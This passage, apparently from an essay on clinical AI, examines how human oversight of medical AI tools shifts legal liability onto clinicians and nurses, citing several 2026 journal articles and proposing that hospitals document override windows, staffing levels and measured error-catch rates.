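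Hospital policy makes the nurse's position worse. Giorgetti and colleagues argue that a duty to oversee implicitly makes the overseer partly responsible and so more likely to be liable. They borrow the phrase "liability sponge" from Elish and Hwang for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's mistakes. Several parties can share liability for the same injury, but the clinician's share may be far larger than their part in the decision, which can partly shield the manufacturer and the hospital.

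Giorgetti and colleagues give the example of a clinic that introduces highly accurate software and has its doctors review the output instead of assessing patients themselves. Because reviewing is quick, the clinic gives each doctor more patients, until the doctors have so little time that they accept whatever the software suggests. Giorgetti and colleagues think a court should look at how oversight worked in practice, and that some of the blame in such cases belongs to the hospital that designed the workflow. They also argue that the more automated a decision is, the smaller the human's share of responsibility should be. By that reasoning, a nurse who fails to veto a wrong dose in time should carry less blame than one who approves it.

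In *Clinician in the loop*, published in *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that clinician oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who reads a thyroid scan as showing a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient could have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor rejects it, they have to document their reasons and reassure the patient, and they may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

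A doctor in that position has good reason to agree with the machine, and the nurse at the pump may have just as strong a reason to let it proceed. A nurse who presses "hold" is on record as having withheld a drug from a patient with a low reading, but nobody's name is recorded if the minute passes. Unless the hospital makes clear that it will support a reasonable "hold" that proves wrong, liability could discourage nurses from using the veto.

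Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?*, published in *The Lancet*, that human oversight of health AI is more symbolic reassurance than real protection. One reason they give is that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning the output properly. Another is that a single reviewer, looking at one patient at a time, can't see harms that fall mainly on particular groups. They also consider it unrealistic to rely on someone always being available in many poorer countries, where clinicians care for very large numbers of patients. They would move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and give communities the authority to suspend harmful systems.

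Human oversight is not always "symbolic", though the word fairly describes an override window that closes before anyone gets to it. In Utah's prescription pilot, for example, physicians did not approve every renewal the AI recommended. Oversight gives more or less protection depending on the task and the time available, and a hospital can measure how much.

The main reply to both articles is that a named clinician keeps accountability clear. A harmed patient can find out who was responsible and ask that person for an explanation, which is much harder when a supplier, a hospital committee and a piece of software each had a part in the decision. Professional bodies tend to favour this arrangement. Medical Protection, which supports doctors in legal disputes, has a framework in which a clinician signs off AI outputs (Medical Brief), and the American College of Physicians says AI should complement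 clinicians' decision-making and not supplant it (Medical Economics).

Clear accountability is worth having, but it doesn't make the clinician better at catching errors. Recording who was responsible is also of limited use to the family if that person had no control over what happened, and the nurse did not choose the sixty-second window, the number of patients or the pump's default action.

A hospital could have a medical director sign a document accepting the length of the override window, the staffing it relies on and the measured rate of missed errors. A patient's family could then question a named person who had the power to decide otherwise. The nurse would remain responsible for what a nurse can control, such as ignoring a message while at the screen and free to respond.

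Such a document would also make the hospital's own tests important evidence. If nurses had stopped 55 of 60 seeded errors in a realistic simulation, the hospital could argue that the veto was a reasonable safeguard that failed in this case. If they had stopped only two, the family's lawyer could show that the hospital knew the veto hardly ever worked and still named the nurse as the overseer.
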